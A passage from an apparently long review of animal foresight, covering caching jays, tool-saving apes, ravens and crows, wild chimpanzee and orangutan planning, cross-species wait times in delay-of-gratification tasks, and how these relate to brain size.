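If scrub-jays picture recovering their food, they might be expected to care how soon they will recover it, because worms rot and other birds steal them. Thom and Clayton gave eight scrub-jays 40 worms and three trays to hide them in, and returned the trays after 1, 25 and 49 hours. Over eight trials the birds developed no preference for any tray. In a second experiment the birds had one tray and 20 worms, and they hid an average of 5.2 worms when the tray was returned after seven minutes and 5.0 when it was returned after 26 hours. The birds may not have learned when each tray would be returned, or they may have learned it and not cared. Either way, these experiments provide no evidence that the length of the wait affects the decision to store.

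Jays' defences against thieves have also served as evidence of foresight. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson argued in 2006 that scrub-jays anticipate theft, because they take precautions when another bird has watched them hide food. Reports of similar behaviour in Eurasian jays have not held up well. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, some of them repeats of earlier work. In one, seven jays could hide food in view of a watching bird or behind a screen. They were expected to use the screen more when the watcher still wanted that food. Instead, the median share hidden behind the screen was 17% when the watcher still wanted the food and 50% when it had already eaten its fill, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments did not repeat the scrub-jay studies, whose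 findings may be sounder.

The case that food-storing birds represent a future goal rests mostly on the breakfast study, since learning at recovery can account for the satiety experiments. If Raby's birds were planning, they were planning in the evening for the following morning. Specialists still take planning seriously, and they may be right. Zentall concludes that animals show some evidence of it, and Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, treat research on crows and jays as a challenge to the idea that mental time travel is uniquely human.

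The caching experiments therefore support a planning horizon of about one night at most, and even that is tentative. None of them tested whether a bird stores food because it expects a winter. The nine-month figure for nutcrackers is how long their stored seeds remain useful, and natural selection could have fitted the storing habit to that interval without any nutcracker anticipating a spring meal. The nutcracker's control-loop goals may therefore extend across most of a year. The evidence for represented goals extends only to the next morning in jays, and there is no estimate for nutcrackers.

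## Do apes, ravens and elephants prepare for events they cannot yet see?

A jay that hides nuts for the next morning may be planning, or it may be following an inherited habit. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing behaviour that no animal inherits, such as saving a bottle cap to trade for food. The psychologist Endel Tulving took the basic design for such tests from an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where everyone else eats pudding and she can't, because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the *spoon test* if it picks up a tool when there is nothing to use it on and keeps it for a later problem.

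### Tools and tokens

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave great apes a version of this test. According to a Scientific American report at the time, they trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit out of an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and let each ape take what it liked from a set of objects, a quarter of which were suitable tools. The ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed whatever it had left behind. An hour later, it could go back and use what it had brought.

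The apes returned with a suitable tool and got the food about 30% of the time, according to Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead*. This rate is better than it sounds, because an ape could fail by taking the wrong object, taking nothing or leaving the tool in the waiting room. Apes also saved tools more often than at baseline when the delay was 14 hours, and when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing.

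Mulcahy and Call tested whether the apes were keeping the tool just because it had brought them food before. In this test, four apes got food if they came back with the tool, and they did not have to use it. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of them never brought it and the other two seldom did.

In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath gave two chimpanzees and an orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden a choice between a small helping of a favourite food and a hose they could use later to get a larger reward. The apes took the hose, according to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*.

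In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task*, Dufour and Sterck (2008) found that none of their chimpanzees saved a token to trade for food later, although three of the same animals passed a tool test. Captive apes often learn to trade objects for food without training, so the exchange task might seem the easier of the two.

Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik. The apes learned to trade a bent strip of metal for a fifth of a banana. In the test, they chose between the strip and three worthless objects, and 15 minutes later a different person asked for the strip in a different place. When the apes could take only one object, the chimpanzee Manda chose, kept and traded the strip in 9 of 13 trials, and the orangutan Naong did so in 11 of 13, where guessing would produce about three. The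 other orangutan, Dunja, chose the strip in 11 of 14 trials but never traded it, because she always joined the male, who took it from her. In a second version, the apes could collect as many objects as they liked with nobody watching. Naong and both chimpanzees then traded the strip in at least half of their trials.

Osvath and Persson suspect that apes need long experience of people as reliable traders to pass an exchange test. Keepers at Furuvik routinely barter with the apes to get stray objects out of the enclosures. The wait in Osvath and Persson's experiment was also only 15 minutes, compared with an hour in Dufour and Sterck's. Monkeys have done worse than apes. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed a similar exchange test, and long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after extensive training.

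In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave similar tasks to five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to use a stone to get food out of a box and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* reports that with the box out of sight and 15 minutes to wait, they chose the stone over useless objects nearly 80% of the time. They almost always chose the bottle cap. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The ravens kept these preferences when the delay was 17 hours, and when choosing the useful object meant giving up a small piece of food.

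### How a stone becomes valuable

The apes and ravens could have passed these tests without picturing the future if the tools themselves had become attractive to them. Animal trainers rely on this effect, which psychologists call *conditioned reinforcement*. A dog that hears a click before every treat comes to like the click, and will then learn tricks with the click as its only reward. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) built a mathematical model of the effect in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. In their model, value spreads backwards from a reward to whatever regularly comes before it.

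Suppose a raven picks up a stone, takes it to the box and gets food. After each step, the bird adjusts the value of the thing it has just dealt with towards the value of whatever came next:

new value = old value + α × (value of what came next − old value)

Here α is the speed of learning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, set α at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. If the values of the stone and the box both start at zero, and we ignore the small amount Lind subtracts for effort, they rise as follows.

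| Completed sequences | Value of box | Value of stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The stone gains no value the first time, because the box that follows it has none yet. Once the box has some value, the stone starts to gain part of it. Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap, so by the end of training the cap would be worth almost as much as the food.

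The same rule sets the value of each action. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2, and the odds that his simulated animals choose one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in value. A fully trained bird would therefore take the cap roughly 50 times as often as the food. It would do so only because it currently values the cap more, although the choice looks like self-control.

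The length of the delay hardly matters either, because these values are long-term memories. A raven that has learned to trade a bottle cap still knows how to do it the next day. If learned value explains the ravens' choices, the results after 17 hours are evidence of how long a preference lasts, not of how far ahead a raven plans.

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of the ape study and the raven study. They chose the right object well above chance in both. They did better on the ravens' schedule than on the apes', just as the real ravens did better than the real apes, because the ravens' schedule included more training and taught them beforehand that the other objects were useless. A simpler model without conditioned reinforcement failed both studies.

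The model matched Mulcahy and Call's control experiment least well, with the simulated apes bringing the tool more often than the real ones. Lind suggests that the real apes may not have seen the connection between the tool and the food, and that giving more weight to the effort of carrying the tool would narrow the gap. That may be right, but a weight chosen after seeing the data would lend the model only weak support.

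Osvath and Kabadayi answered their critics in 2018 by defining flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot sense, in matters for which it has no inborn tendency. Lind's simulated ravens meet this definition without representing any future event, so the definition doesn't help distinguish foresight from learned value. Osvath and Persson make a better argument using Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees, which had been rewarded many times for handing over the token. Chimpanzees guided by learned value should have collected it, but these didn't. This suggests that an animal needs something besides a well-rewarded object, though it could be experience with traders rather than foresight.

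### A choice between useful tools

A better test offers an animal several tools that have all earned it food, only one of which will work next time. The animal can't pick the right one by learned value alone. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) ran a preregistered test of this kind in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included Clayton and Suddendorf, who had criticised her work on jays.

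Each crow first learned to push meat out of a tube with a stick, release food from a platform by dropping a stone on it, and put a hook into a dispenser. It then learned a routine with the tube:

1. The crow sees the baited tube for one minute and moves to the next compartment.
2. Five minutes later, it chooses one of five objects: the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple.
3. Ten minutes after that, it can return to the tube with the object it chose.

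For the test, the experimenters kept the routine but replaced the tube with the platform in half the trials and with the dispenser in the other half. Of the nine crows that began training, four reached the test. One chose the right tool in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and the fourth in 3. Guessing would give 2. The stick had earned the most food in this routine, so birds that chose tools by learned value should have kept choosing it.

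Lind's model can't easily explain this, but a slightly richer learning account might. The crow may remember the platform it saw five minutes ago, and that memory may prompt it to take the stone it has always used there, without any thought of going back. A finding with children suggests that such a memory isn't enough. Children under five who clearly remembered which problem they had seen still chose at random between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it. But the crows had far more practice at matching tools to problems.

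Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out learning, and propose a control that could distinguish it from planning. The experimenter would remove or destroy the apparatus while the crow watches, before it chooses. A crow preparing for the apparatus to return should then take the apple, while one only reacting to a memory should still take the stone. Jonathan Redshaw, who works with Suddendorf, suggested the same control for the ravens. According to Scientific American, ape researchers have already used another control, offering a second tool that has the same pleasant associations but no further use.

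### Preparing for two outcomes

People can also prepare for several possible outcomes when only one will happen. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a treat in at the top, and it falls out of one of two openings at the bottom. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues summarise the results in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025). Four-year-olds put a hand under each opening from the first trial. Two-year-olds usually covered only one, and none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans covered both on their first trial. One chimpanzee later covered both in 34 of 84 trials, but it kept going back to covering just one.

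Chimpanzees have done better in other tests. Engelmann and colleagues set up two trays of food that would tip towards a human competitor if a falling rock hit them, unless the chimpanzee held them steady. Chimpanzees were more likely to steady both trays when the rock fell through a forked tube than through a straight one. Redshaw and Suddendorf dispute the study's design and interpretation. In another experiment by Engelmann's group, chimpanzees pulled two ropes more often when they didn't know which of two boxes held food. But the food was already in one of the boxes, so they were allowing for uncertainty about the present rather than the future. Hope and colleagues also mention unpublished work in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both openings of a forked tube on their first attempt, which would count against a sharp divide between apes and four-year-olds.

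Hope and colleagues gave the forked tube to 12 Asian elephants in Thailand, which had to catch pieces of apple or sugar cane with their trunks. Eight of them covered both openings at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so regularly. She began after 205 trials and then covered both in 89 of her next 192 trials alone. She probably learned by trial and error.

The other elephants' failure isn't strong evidence that they couldn't imagine two outcomes. Covering both openings is physically awkward, because an elephant has to put the tip of its trunk under one and a loop of trunk under the other, and Nammei caught fewer than half of the pieces that fell into the loop. The elephants may also have had little motivation, since the prize was a morsel of food and an elephant may eat 250 kg a day. Three-year-old children also do about as well as four-year-olds once someone has shown them that they can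 cover either one opening or both.

The forked tube doesn't test how far ahead an animal looks. The treat falls within seconds, so an animal that covers only one opening might still be able to prepare for a single event the next day. There is little other evidence for elephants. In one experiment, they waited up to 45 seconds for a partner before pulling a rope that only two elephants could work. According to one anecdote, captive elephants in Asia stuff mud into the bells around their necks, perhaps so that their keepers won't hear them later that night.

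### Plans in the wild

Wild apes can benefit from thinking a day ahead, for example by reaching ripe fruit before their competitors. Adult male orangutans in Sumatra always face in one direction when they give loud calls, which carry for more than a kilometre. Van Schaik, Damerius and Isler (2013), in *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*, compared the direction of 41 calls made around bedtime with the caller's route the next day. If the two were unrelated, they would differ by 90 degrees on average. The typical difference was between 50 and 70 degrees, and the calls predicted travel direction better than chance until about four the next afternoon, about 22 hours after the call.

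In 18 cases the call pointed well away from the male's direction in the hour before he nested, yet it still predicted his direction the following afternoon, so the males weren't simply continuing on their earlier course. Males often made a detour in the morning, probably to feed, and later resumed the direction of the call. Females who heard an evening call tended to set off towards it in the morning, while other males moved away. The caller probably had a destination in mind, although one dominant male made 30 of the 41 calls.

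In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, Karline Janmaat and her colleagues followed five female chimpanzees for 275 days. The Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig* reports that the females left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when breakfast was figs or other fruit that runs out quickly. They had also placed their nests more towards these sites than towards longer-lasting fruit. Janmaat's *What animals do not do or fail to find* adds that the females left early for figs only when the trees were far away, so they reached distant and nearby trees at about the same time. A chimpanzee merely eager for figs would have no reason to leave earlier for distant trees. The position of the nests suggests that the females had chosen their breakfast the evening before.

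Chimpanzees also bring tools to termite nests. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) traces the origin of 337 tools in the Republic of Congo, using video mostly from remote cameras. The chimpanzees brought 190 of their 239 fishing probes with them. The probes are fragile and made from particular herbs that may not grow near the nest. The chimpanzees brought only 8 of 42 puncturing sticks, which are sturdy and often remain at a nest from earlier visits. They never brought a puncturing stick to a nest above ground, where it would be useless, so they seem to know which kind of nest they are going to. But the cameras seldom recorded the start of a trip, and some chimpanzees may have seen the nest before they made the tool. Musgrave and colleagues treat the behaviour as planning for a present hunger,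 and it may involve looking only minutes ahead.

### Is foresight unique to humans?

Osvath and Clayton think that human foresight differs from that of apes and crows in degree. Osvath's best-known case is a male chimpanzee at Furuvik that collected stones before the zoo opened and later threw them at visitors. In *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, Osvath and Karvonen (2012) describe how he later prepared to deceive visitors, and they think he may have done so by recombining memories of past events. This evidence comes from a single animal.

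Suddendorf and Redshaw think people differ from other animals in kind, because only people build several versions of the future and understand that each is just a possibility. They point out that apes often seem insensitive to the details of what is coming. In an experiment by Bräuer and Call, for example, apes that would need at least eight tools for a future task made fewer than two on average.

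Corballis once agreed with Suddendorf but changed his mind in 2013, largely because of recordings from rats. The rat hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded many of these cells at once while rats looked for food in an arena two metres square. Just before a rat set off for a place where it expected food, its place cells often fired in rapid sequence, in the order of the spots along the route it was about to take. Corballis took such sequences, known as *hippocampal replay*, as a sign that mental time travel has a long evolutionary history, but Suddendorf was not persuaded.

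Replay gives a physical measure of how far ahead an animal is looking. In these recordings the distance was short, since a rat can run such a route in a few seconds. It is less clear whether the rat experiences anything like imagining the trip. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) points out that the hippocampus takes part in many abilities that don't obviously involve remembering particular events.

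The two sides now agree on more than they used to. Suddendorf and Clayton have both endorsed the conclusion that crows can plan for a specific future use of a tool. The two sides still disagree about whether any animal can imagine several futures, or events unlike those it has met before. An animal could lack both abilities and still represent a goal that lies a day away.

The table gives the longest interval in the evidence for each species, and how much of it the evidence supports as a planning horizon.

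| Species | Longest interval | Supported planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutan | 22 hours (travel direction) | about a day, mostly from one male |
| Chimpanzee | overnight (nest position) | one night |
| Bonobo | 14 hours (saved tool) | uncertain, since learned value could explain it |
| Raven | 17 hours (saved stone or bottle cap) | uncertain, for the same reason |
| Western scrub-jay | overnight (breakfast study) | one night, tentatively |
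| New Caledonian crow | 10 minutes (saved tool) | 10 minutes |
| Asian elephant | 45 seconds (waiting for a partner) | under a minute |
| Rat | a few seconds (replay) | a few seconds |

These figures are minimums, and they depend heavily on what researchers chose to test. They don't show that a crow looks further ahead than an elephant, because no one tested whether elephants would save a tool. All of the horizons are strikingly short. Levin's diagrams give a dog a horizon of up to two weeks, but the longest planning horizon with good support in any of these species is about a day, in an ape.

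## How long will animals wait for a larger reward, and what does waiting measure?

Planning tests are hard to compare between species because most need their own apparatus and long training. Waiting is easier to measure. An experimenter offers an animal a little food now or more food later, and measures how long the delay can get before the animal takes the smaller amount. Psychologists have run tests like this on pigeons, monkeys, apes, parrots and cuttlefish. The tests give a maximum delay in seconds for each species, but that delay may not measure how far ahead an animal looks, as a test of Levin's claim would require.

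### Finding a wait time

In the *delay-choice* procedure, the animal picks one option and can't change its mind. In the *delay-maintenance* procedure, the smaller reward stays within reach, so the animal can take it at any moment. Delay maintenance therefore requires more inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response.

Stevens and Mühlhoff (2012), in *Intertemporal choice in lemurs*, used delay choice at a Berlin zoo. A lemur reached through one of two holes, for either two pieces of apple at once or six pieces after a delay. The delay started at zero and changed as follows:

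1. Each daily session includes ten free choices.
2. If the lemur takes the six pieces at least seven times, the next session's delay is one second longer.
3. If it takes them three times or fewer, the next delay is one second shorter. Otherwise the delay stays the same.
4. Testing stops when the average delay over five sessions is within 10% of the average over the five before.

The final average is the *wait time*, the delay at which the animal chooses each option about equally often. The five lemurs that finished averaged 17 seconds.

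Psychologists usually describe such choices as *temporal discounting*, in which a reward loses value the longer it is delayed. A hyperbolic curve fits animals' choices well:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

A larger k means steeper discounting. Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two New World monkeys*, found that common marmosets would wait 14.4 seconds for six food pellets when they could have two at once. At that delay the two options have equal value, so 2 = 6 ÷ (1 + 14.4k), and k is about 0.14 per second. At this rate, a pellet loses half its value in the first 7 seconds of delay and half of what remains in the next 14.

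The table shows average wait times from delay-choice tests, as compiled in *Self-control* (Suter, Radford and Houston, 2026). The chimpanzee and bonobo figures come from *The evolutionary origins of human patience* (Rosati, Stevens and colleagues, 2007).

| Species | Wait time (seconds) | Animals tested | Pieces offered (later or now) | Body mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 4.9 | 7 | 30 or 5 | 0.27 |
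| Cotton-top tamarin | 7.9 | 6 | 6 or 2 | 0.43 |
| Rat | 10.3 | 21 | 3 or 1 | 0.39 |
| Common marmoset | 14.4 | 5 | 6 or 2 | 0.32 |
| Lemurs (three species) | 14.8–17.9 | 5 | 6 or 2 | 2.4–3.6 |
| Brown capuchin, first study | 21.7 | 12 | 3 or 1 | 2.9 |
| Long-tailed macaque, first study | 24.3 | 12 | 3 or 1 | 4.3 |
| Long-tailed macaque, second study | 38.8 | 2 | 6 or 2 | 4.3 |
| Gorilla | 44.0 | 4 | 3 or 1 | 121 |
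| Orangutan | 49.6 | 8 | 3 or 1 | 59 |
| Bonobo | 74.4 | 5 | 6 or 2 | 39 |
| Spider monkey | 76.0 | 12 | 3 or 1 | 7.5 |
| Brown capuchin, second study | 81.1 | 16 | 6 or 2 | 2.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 122.6 | 5 | 6 or 2 | 45 |

The pigeons could get six times as much food by waiting, while the other animals could get only three times as much. In the hyperbolic formula, the pigeons' discount rate (k) is about 1, so they would wait only about 2 seconds for three times as much food.

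The two capuchin results are a reason to be cautious about the rest of the table. The lower figure puts capuchins just above lemurs, and the higher one puts them above bonobos, although some of the same monkeys took part in both studies. One study offered one piece or three and the other offered two or six, but the ratio was the same, and animals generally respond to the ratio rather than the absolute amounts. The nearly fourfold difference must come from something else in the procedure.

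The difference between chimpanzees and bonobos has held up better. Rosati and Hare (2013), in *Chimpanzees and Bonobos Exhibit Emotional Responses to Decision Outcomes*, tested 23 chimpanzees and 15 bonobos at African sanctuaries. Chimpanzees chose to wait in 64% of trials with a one-minute delay and 55% with a two-minute delay, compared with 55% and 47% for bonobos. Both species scored about three times higher on a scale of scratching, whimpering and banging after choosing the delayed food than after choosing the immediate food. A wait time may therefore partly reflect how unpleasant an animal finds the wait.

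### Crows, parrots and cuttlefish

Researchers have mostly tested crows and parrots with delay maintenance tasks, in which the animal has to keep resisting food it could eat. In an exchange task, the bird gets a piece of food and can trade it for something better if it still has the first piece when the delay ends. In an accumulation task, food piles up within reach until the animal starts eating. Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019), in *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, report that one carrion crow waited ten minutes in an exchange task.

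That is about five times the chimpanzees' average in the table, but it is the best performance of a single bird. The best figures for primates are also much higher than their averages. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* (Brucks, Petelle and colleagues, 2021) cites exchange studies in which long-tailed macaques waited up to ten minutes and chimpanzees up to eight. The macaques' longest wait was therefore longer than the chimpanzees', although their average in the table is less than a third of the chimpanzees' average.

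Results for African grey parrots vary even more. Three greys would not wait more than a few seconds in an accumulation task, while another, which had learned to obey the word "wait", lasted 15 minutes. Brucks and colleagues tested eight greys with a motorised device that brought a sunflower seed within reach first and a piece of walnut later. The greys' longest successful delays averaged 29 seconds, compared with 8 to 20 seconds for three species of macaw. When the walnut came first, or when both items were seeds, the birds nearly always took the first item, so they were evidently waiting for the walnut and had not just learned to ignore whatever came first.

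The kind of reward also matters. Miller and colleagues reported that crows were almost 15 times as likely to trade for better food as for more of the same food when the delay was only two seconds. The wait times in the table are all for more of the same food, so we can't add the birds' results to it.

Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, gave cuttlefish a choice between two chambers, one with food available immediately and the other with preferred food available only after a delay. When a cuttlefish approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other. The longest delays the animals tolerated ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. Live Science's *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'* reports that they mostly sat at the bottom of the tank watching both options, and sometimes turned away from the immediately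 available food. These are maximum delays for better food, so they don't show that cuttlefish are as patient as chimpanzees.

### When waiting stops paying

Comparative psychologists usually treat a longer wait as a sign of better self-control. Suter and colleagues disagree, because an animal that waits too long gets less food per minute. They calculate a *critical delay*, beyond which the animal would get food faster by taking the smaller reward.

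A marmoset takes about 8 seconds to eat two pellets, or 4 seconds per pellet. At that rate, six pellets should take no more than 24 seconds, including the wait. Eating them takes 18, which leaves 6 seconds for waiting. Suter and colleagues also allow for the energy the animal uses, which gives this formula for the critical delay, D*:

D* = (A × h2 − h1) ÷ (1 − z)

Here A is the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller, and h1 and h2 are the times needed to eat the larger and smaller rewards. The metabolic term is

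z = m × h2 × y ÷ E

where m is the energy the animal burns per second while waiting, y is the extra it burns while eating (as a multiple of m), and E is the energy in the smaller reward. If eating is hard work, sitting still is cheap by comparison, so z is larger and the animal should accept a longer delay.

For the marmoset, z = 0.95 × 8 × 0.5 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.003, so the critical delay is still about 6 seconds. Real marmosets waited 14.4 seconds, which Suter and colleagues accept that their model can't explain. They also propose judging self-control by how closely an animal's wait matches its critical delay, and the marmosets did badly on that measure. Cotton-top tamarins did better, waiting 7.9 seconds, close to the 8.6 that Stevens and colleagues predicted from eating times alone. But the average eating times in that paper would give only about 5 seconds, so the match may be less close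 than it appears.

The model does better at predicting the direction of some changes. In one experiment, rats had to pull a lever for either reward. When both levers became harder to pull, the rats chose the larger, later reward more often. The model predicts this if we count the effort of pulling as part of the effort of eating.

Suter and colleagues also suggest that metabolism could explain why larger-brained species wait longer. Those species also tend to have larger bodies, which burn more energy per second. Metabolism can't explain how long marmosets and tamarins wait, because z is close to zero for both and a change in metabolic rate would hardly affect the critical delay. For apes, the model gives much higher values of z, 0.80 for a bonobo and 0.89 for a chimpanzee. Their critical delays are 49 and 94 seconds, which are at least the same order of magnitude as their actual waits of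 74 and 123 seconds.

These high values depend on unrealistic assumptions. The model assumes that every species gets the marmoset's reward of 1,300 joules, the energy in about a tenth of a gram of dry food. Rosati and Hare's chimpanzees got slices of banana, and even 3 grams of banana contains about 11,000 joules. With a reward of that size, the chimpanzee's critical delay falls from 94 seconds to about 11 seconds. The model also assumes that an ape burns three times as much energy while eating as while waiting. If the ape burns only twice as much, the critical delay is 18 seconds even with the 1,300-joule reward.

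The model's eating times are also a problem. It assumes 10 seconds for the smaller reward and 20 for the larger, which gives a black lemur a critical delay of 10.9 seconds, not far from the 14.8 seconds one lemur waited. But Stevens and Mühlhoff timed that lemur, and she put both pieces of the small reward in her mouth within 2 seconds and all six pieces of the large one within about 19. With these times the critical delay is negative, so she shouldn't have waited at all. The timing left out the chewing of the last piece, but that chewing would have had to take about 14 seconds to make up the difference.

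The largest apes fit the model worst. Under the assumptions used for bonobos and chimpanzees, z is greater than 1 for orangutans and gorillas, meaning that the extra effort of eating the small reward would use more energy than the food contains. The model then has no critical delay, and the ape should wait for the larger reward however long it takes. But orangutans and gorillas waited less than a minute, a shorter time than the smaller bonobos and chimpanzees did. The metabolic explanation therefore has little support, though Suter and colleagues are still right that a longer wait isn't always a better choice.

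### Patient foragers

The best choice also depends on the pause between eating and the next trial. In the lemur study, this pause was 30 seconds. A lemur maximising its food per second would not wait at all if it ignored the pause, but would wait 55 seconds on average if it took the pause into account. The lemurs waited 17 seconds, which fits neither prediction. The bonobos' choices were consistent with counting the pause.

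Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, tested whether this kind of task misleads animals. Four rhesus monkeys chose between a small amount of juice soon and a larger amount up to 6 seconds later. A blank period after the juice made every trial equally long, so taking the small amount didn't bring the next trial sooner. The monkeys would have got the most juice by always choosing the larger amount. Instead they discounted steeply, with a discount rate (k) between 0.38 and 0.77, so a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved the juice's value to them.

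In the same sessions, the monkeys did a task that imitated feeding in a patch of fruit. Each time a monkey stayed in the patch, it got juice after 0.6 seconds, but slightly less than the time before. If it left, it got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the session, and then the juice returned to its full amount. A monkey that discounted as steeply as in the first task would have stayed long after the juice had dwindled, to avoid the delay. All four left much earlier, close to the point that would bring them the most juice over time. A monkey that was unusually impatient in one task on a given day was not reliably impatient in the other.

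Blanchard and Hayden suggest that animals seem impulsive in the choice task because they have trouble understanding how it works. Their study used only four monkeys and delays under 13 seconds, so we can't tell from it whether this also applies to apes that wait for minutes. But their suggestion raises a problem for using wait times to test Levin's claim, because cleverer species could wait longer if they understand the task better, without looking any further ahead in the rest of their lives.

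Wait times can also be much shorter than planning horizons. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest seem to choose their breakfast site the evening before, yet captive chimpanzees wait only about two minutes for extra food. An animal can expect a reward and still decide that it isn't worth the wait, so a wait time measures how much delay the animal will accept for a particular reward, not how far ahead it can plan.

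### Waiting and travelling

If a single ability determined how far an animal's goals extend in both time and space, the more patient of two species should also travel further for food. Marmosets and tamarins make a good comparison because they are closely related and have similar brains, bodies and family lives, but even the least patient marmoset waited longer than the most patient tamarin.

Stevens, Rosati and colleagues (2005), in *Will Travel for Food*, tested four tamarins and four marmosets in a long enclosure. One box, 35 centimetres away, held a few pellets. Another held three times as many and was placed up to 245 centimetres away. The tamarins chose the larger reward equally often at every distance. The marmosets, which had waited longer than the tamarins in the earlier study, chose it less often at the two greatest distances.

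The time the journey took can't explain this. Marmosets ran more slowly than tamarins, but they reached the far box in much less time than they would wait for food. Given their discount rate (k) from the waiting test, they should always have gone for the larger reward. Something else about the distance must have deterred them, perhaps the effort or a fear of hawks, which they had seen from their colony room.

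Stevens and colleagues think diet explains both results. Marmosets spend about 70% of their feeding time on gum, which they get by scratching bark and waiting for it to ooze out. Tamarins eat more insects, which they have to find over a wider area and grab quickly. In the wild, tamarins travel about 1,700 metres a day, compared with 700 for marmosets. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two species can't establish it, since they may differ in other ways that matter, such as muscle mass or the energy they use in running.

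The experiment shows that willingness to wait and willingness to travel are separate traits, at least in these monkeys. This fits Pezzulo and Levin's recent view that the dimensions of the cone can vary independently, but it also makes animals harder to rank by the overall size of their cones. Marmosets rank higher on time and tamarins on space, so their order depends on how much weight we give to each. The experiment doesn't measure the limits of either species' goals, since a marmoset that travels 700 metres a day can clearly pursue food more than 245 centimetres away.

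## Do bigger-brained species show more patience and self-control?

A chimpanzee will wait about two minutes for extra food, while a cotton-top tamarin will wait about eight seconds. The chimpanzee is also the better problem-solver, which fits Levin's claim, but it weighs about a hundred times as much and eats different things. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers need to compare many species and account for common descent. Two studies from 2014 come closest to doing this, one comparing wait times and the other comparing results on tests of inhibitory control. Both relied mainly on brain size as a stand-in for intelligence.

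### Wait times in 13 primates

Stevens (2014), in *Evolutionary pressures on primate intertemporal choice*, gathered wait times for 13 species, from marmosets to gorillas, and tested three possible explanations for why some wait longer than others. Larger animals might wait longer because they burn energy more slowly for their weight and live longer. More intelligent animals might wait longer, which Stevens tested using brain size as a proxy for intelligence. Living in a large group might also favour animals that can hold back.

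Stevens merged body mass, brain volume, lifespan and home range into a single composite because they correlated with one another at 0.91 to 0.98. The composite's correlation with wait time was 0.85, so it accounted for about 72% of the variation between species. Relative brain size, which corrects for body size, had a correlation of −0.06, and group size had a correlation of 0.4, which was not statistically significant. When he put all three into a phylogenetic regression, only the composite predicted wait times.

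Stevens had to merge the four traits because 13 species are too few to separate their effects. If brain volume and body mass correlate at 0.98, for example, body mass accounts for 96% of the variation in brain volume, and any separate effect of the brain has to be estimated from the other 4%. The margin of error on that estimate is about five times what it would be if the two traits were unrelated. So the composite may predict patience because large-brained primates are more intelligent, because they are bigger, or because they live longer. Stevens doubts that lifespan matters much, since the waits last only seconds in lives that last decades. He favours metabolism as the explanation but lacked the data to test it, and the metabolic model described earlier fits the largest apes badly.

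The result for relative brain size is only weak evidence against a link with intelligence. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.51, so the relation could be fairly strong in either direction. Absolute brain size also predicts G better than relative brain size does in primates, so relative brain size may be the wrong proxy for intelligence.

Home range, which is part of the composite, is a crude measure of reach in space. Primates that wait longer also have larger home ranges, but this may reflect body size rather than Levin's single scale, since a large animal needs more food, and therefore more land, however far ahead it plans.

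### Reaching round the cylinder

MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, most of them primates, for *The Evolution of Self-Control*. In the *cylinder task*, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps the tube for a transparent one, and in each of ten trials the animal has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the *A-not-B task*, the animal finds food in container A three times. It then watches the experimenter move the food from A to container B, and gets one chance to search.

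Species that did well on the cylinder task tended to do well on the A-not-B task, with a correlation of 0.53. Absolute brain volume predicted performance better than the other brain measures did. It explained 43% to 60% of the variation in cylinder task scores and in a combined score for both tasks, while relative brain size explained only 3% of the variation in the combined score. Asian elephants had the largest brains in the study but scored zero on the A-not-B task. Brain volume predicted scores on that task well only when MacLean and colleagues excluded the elephants.

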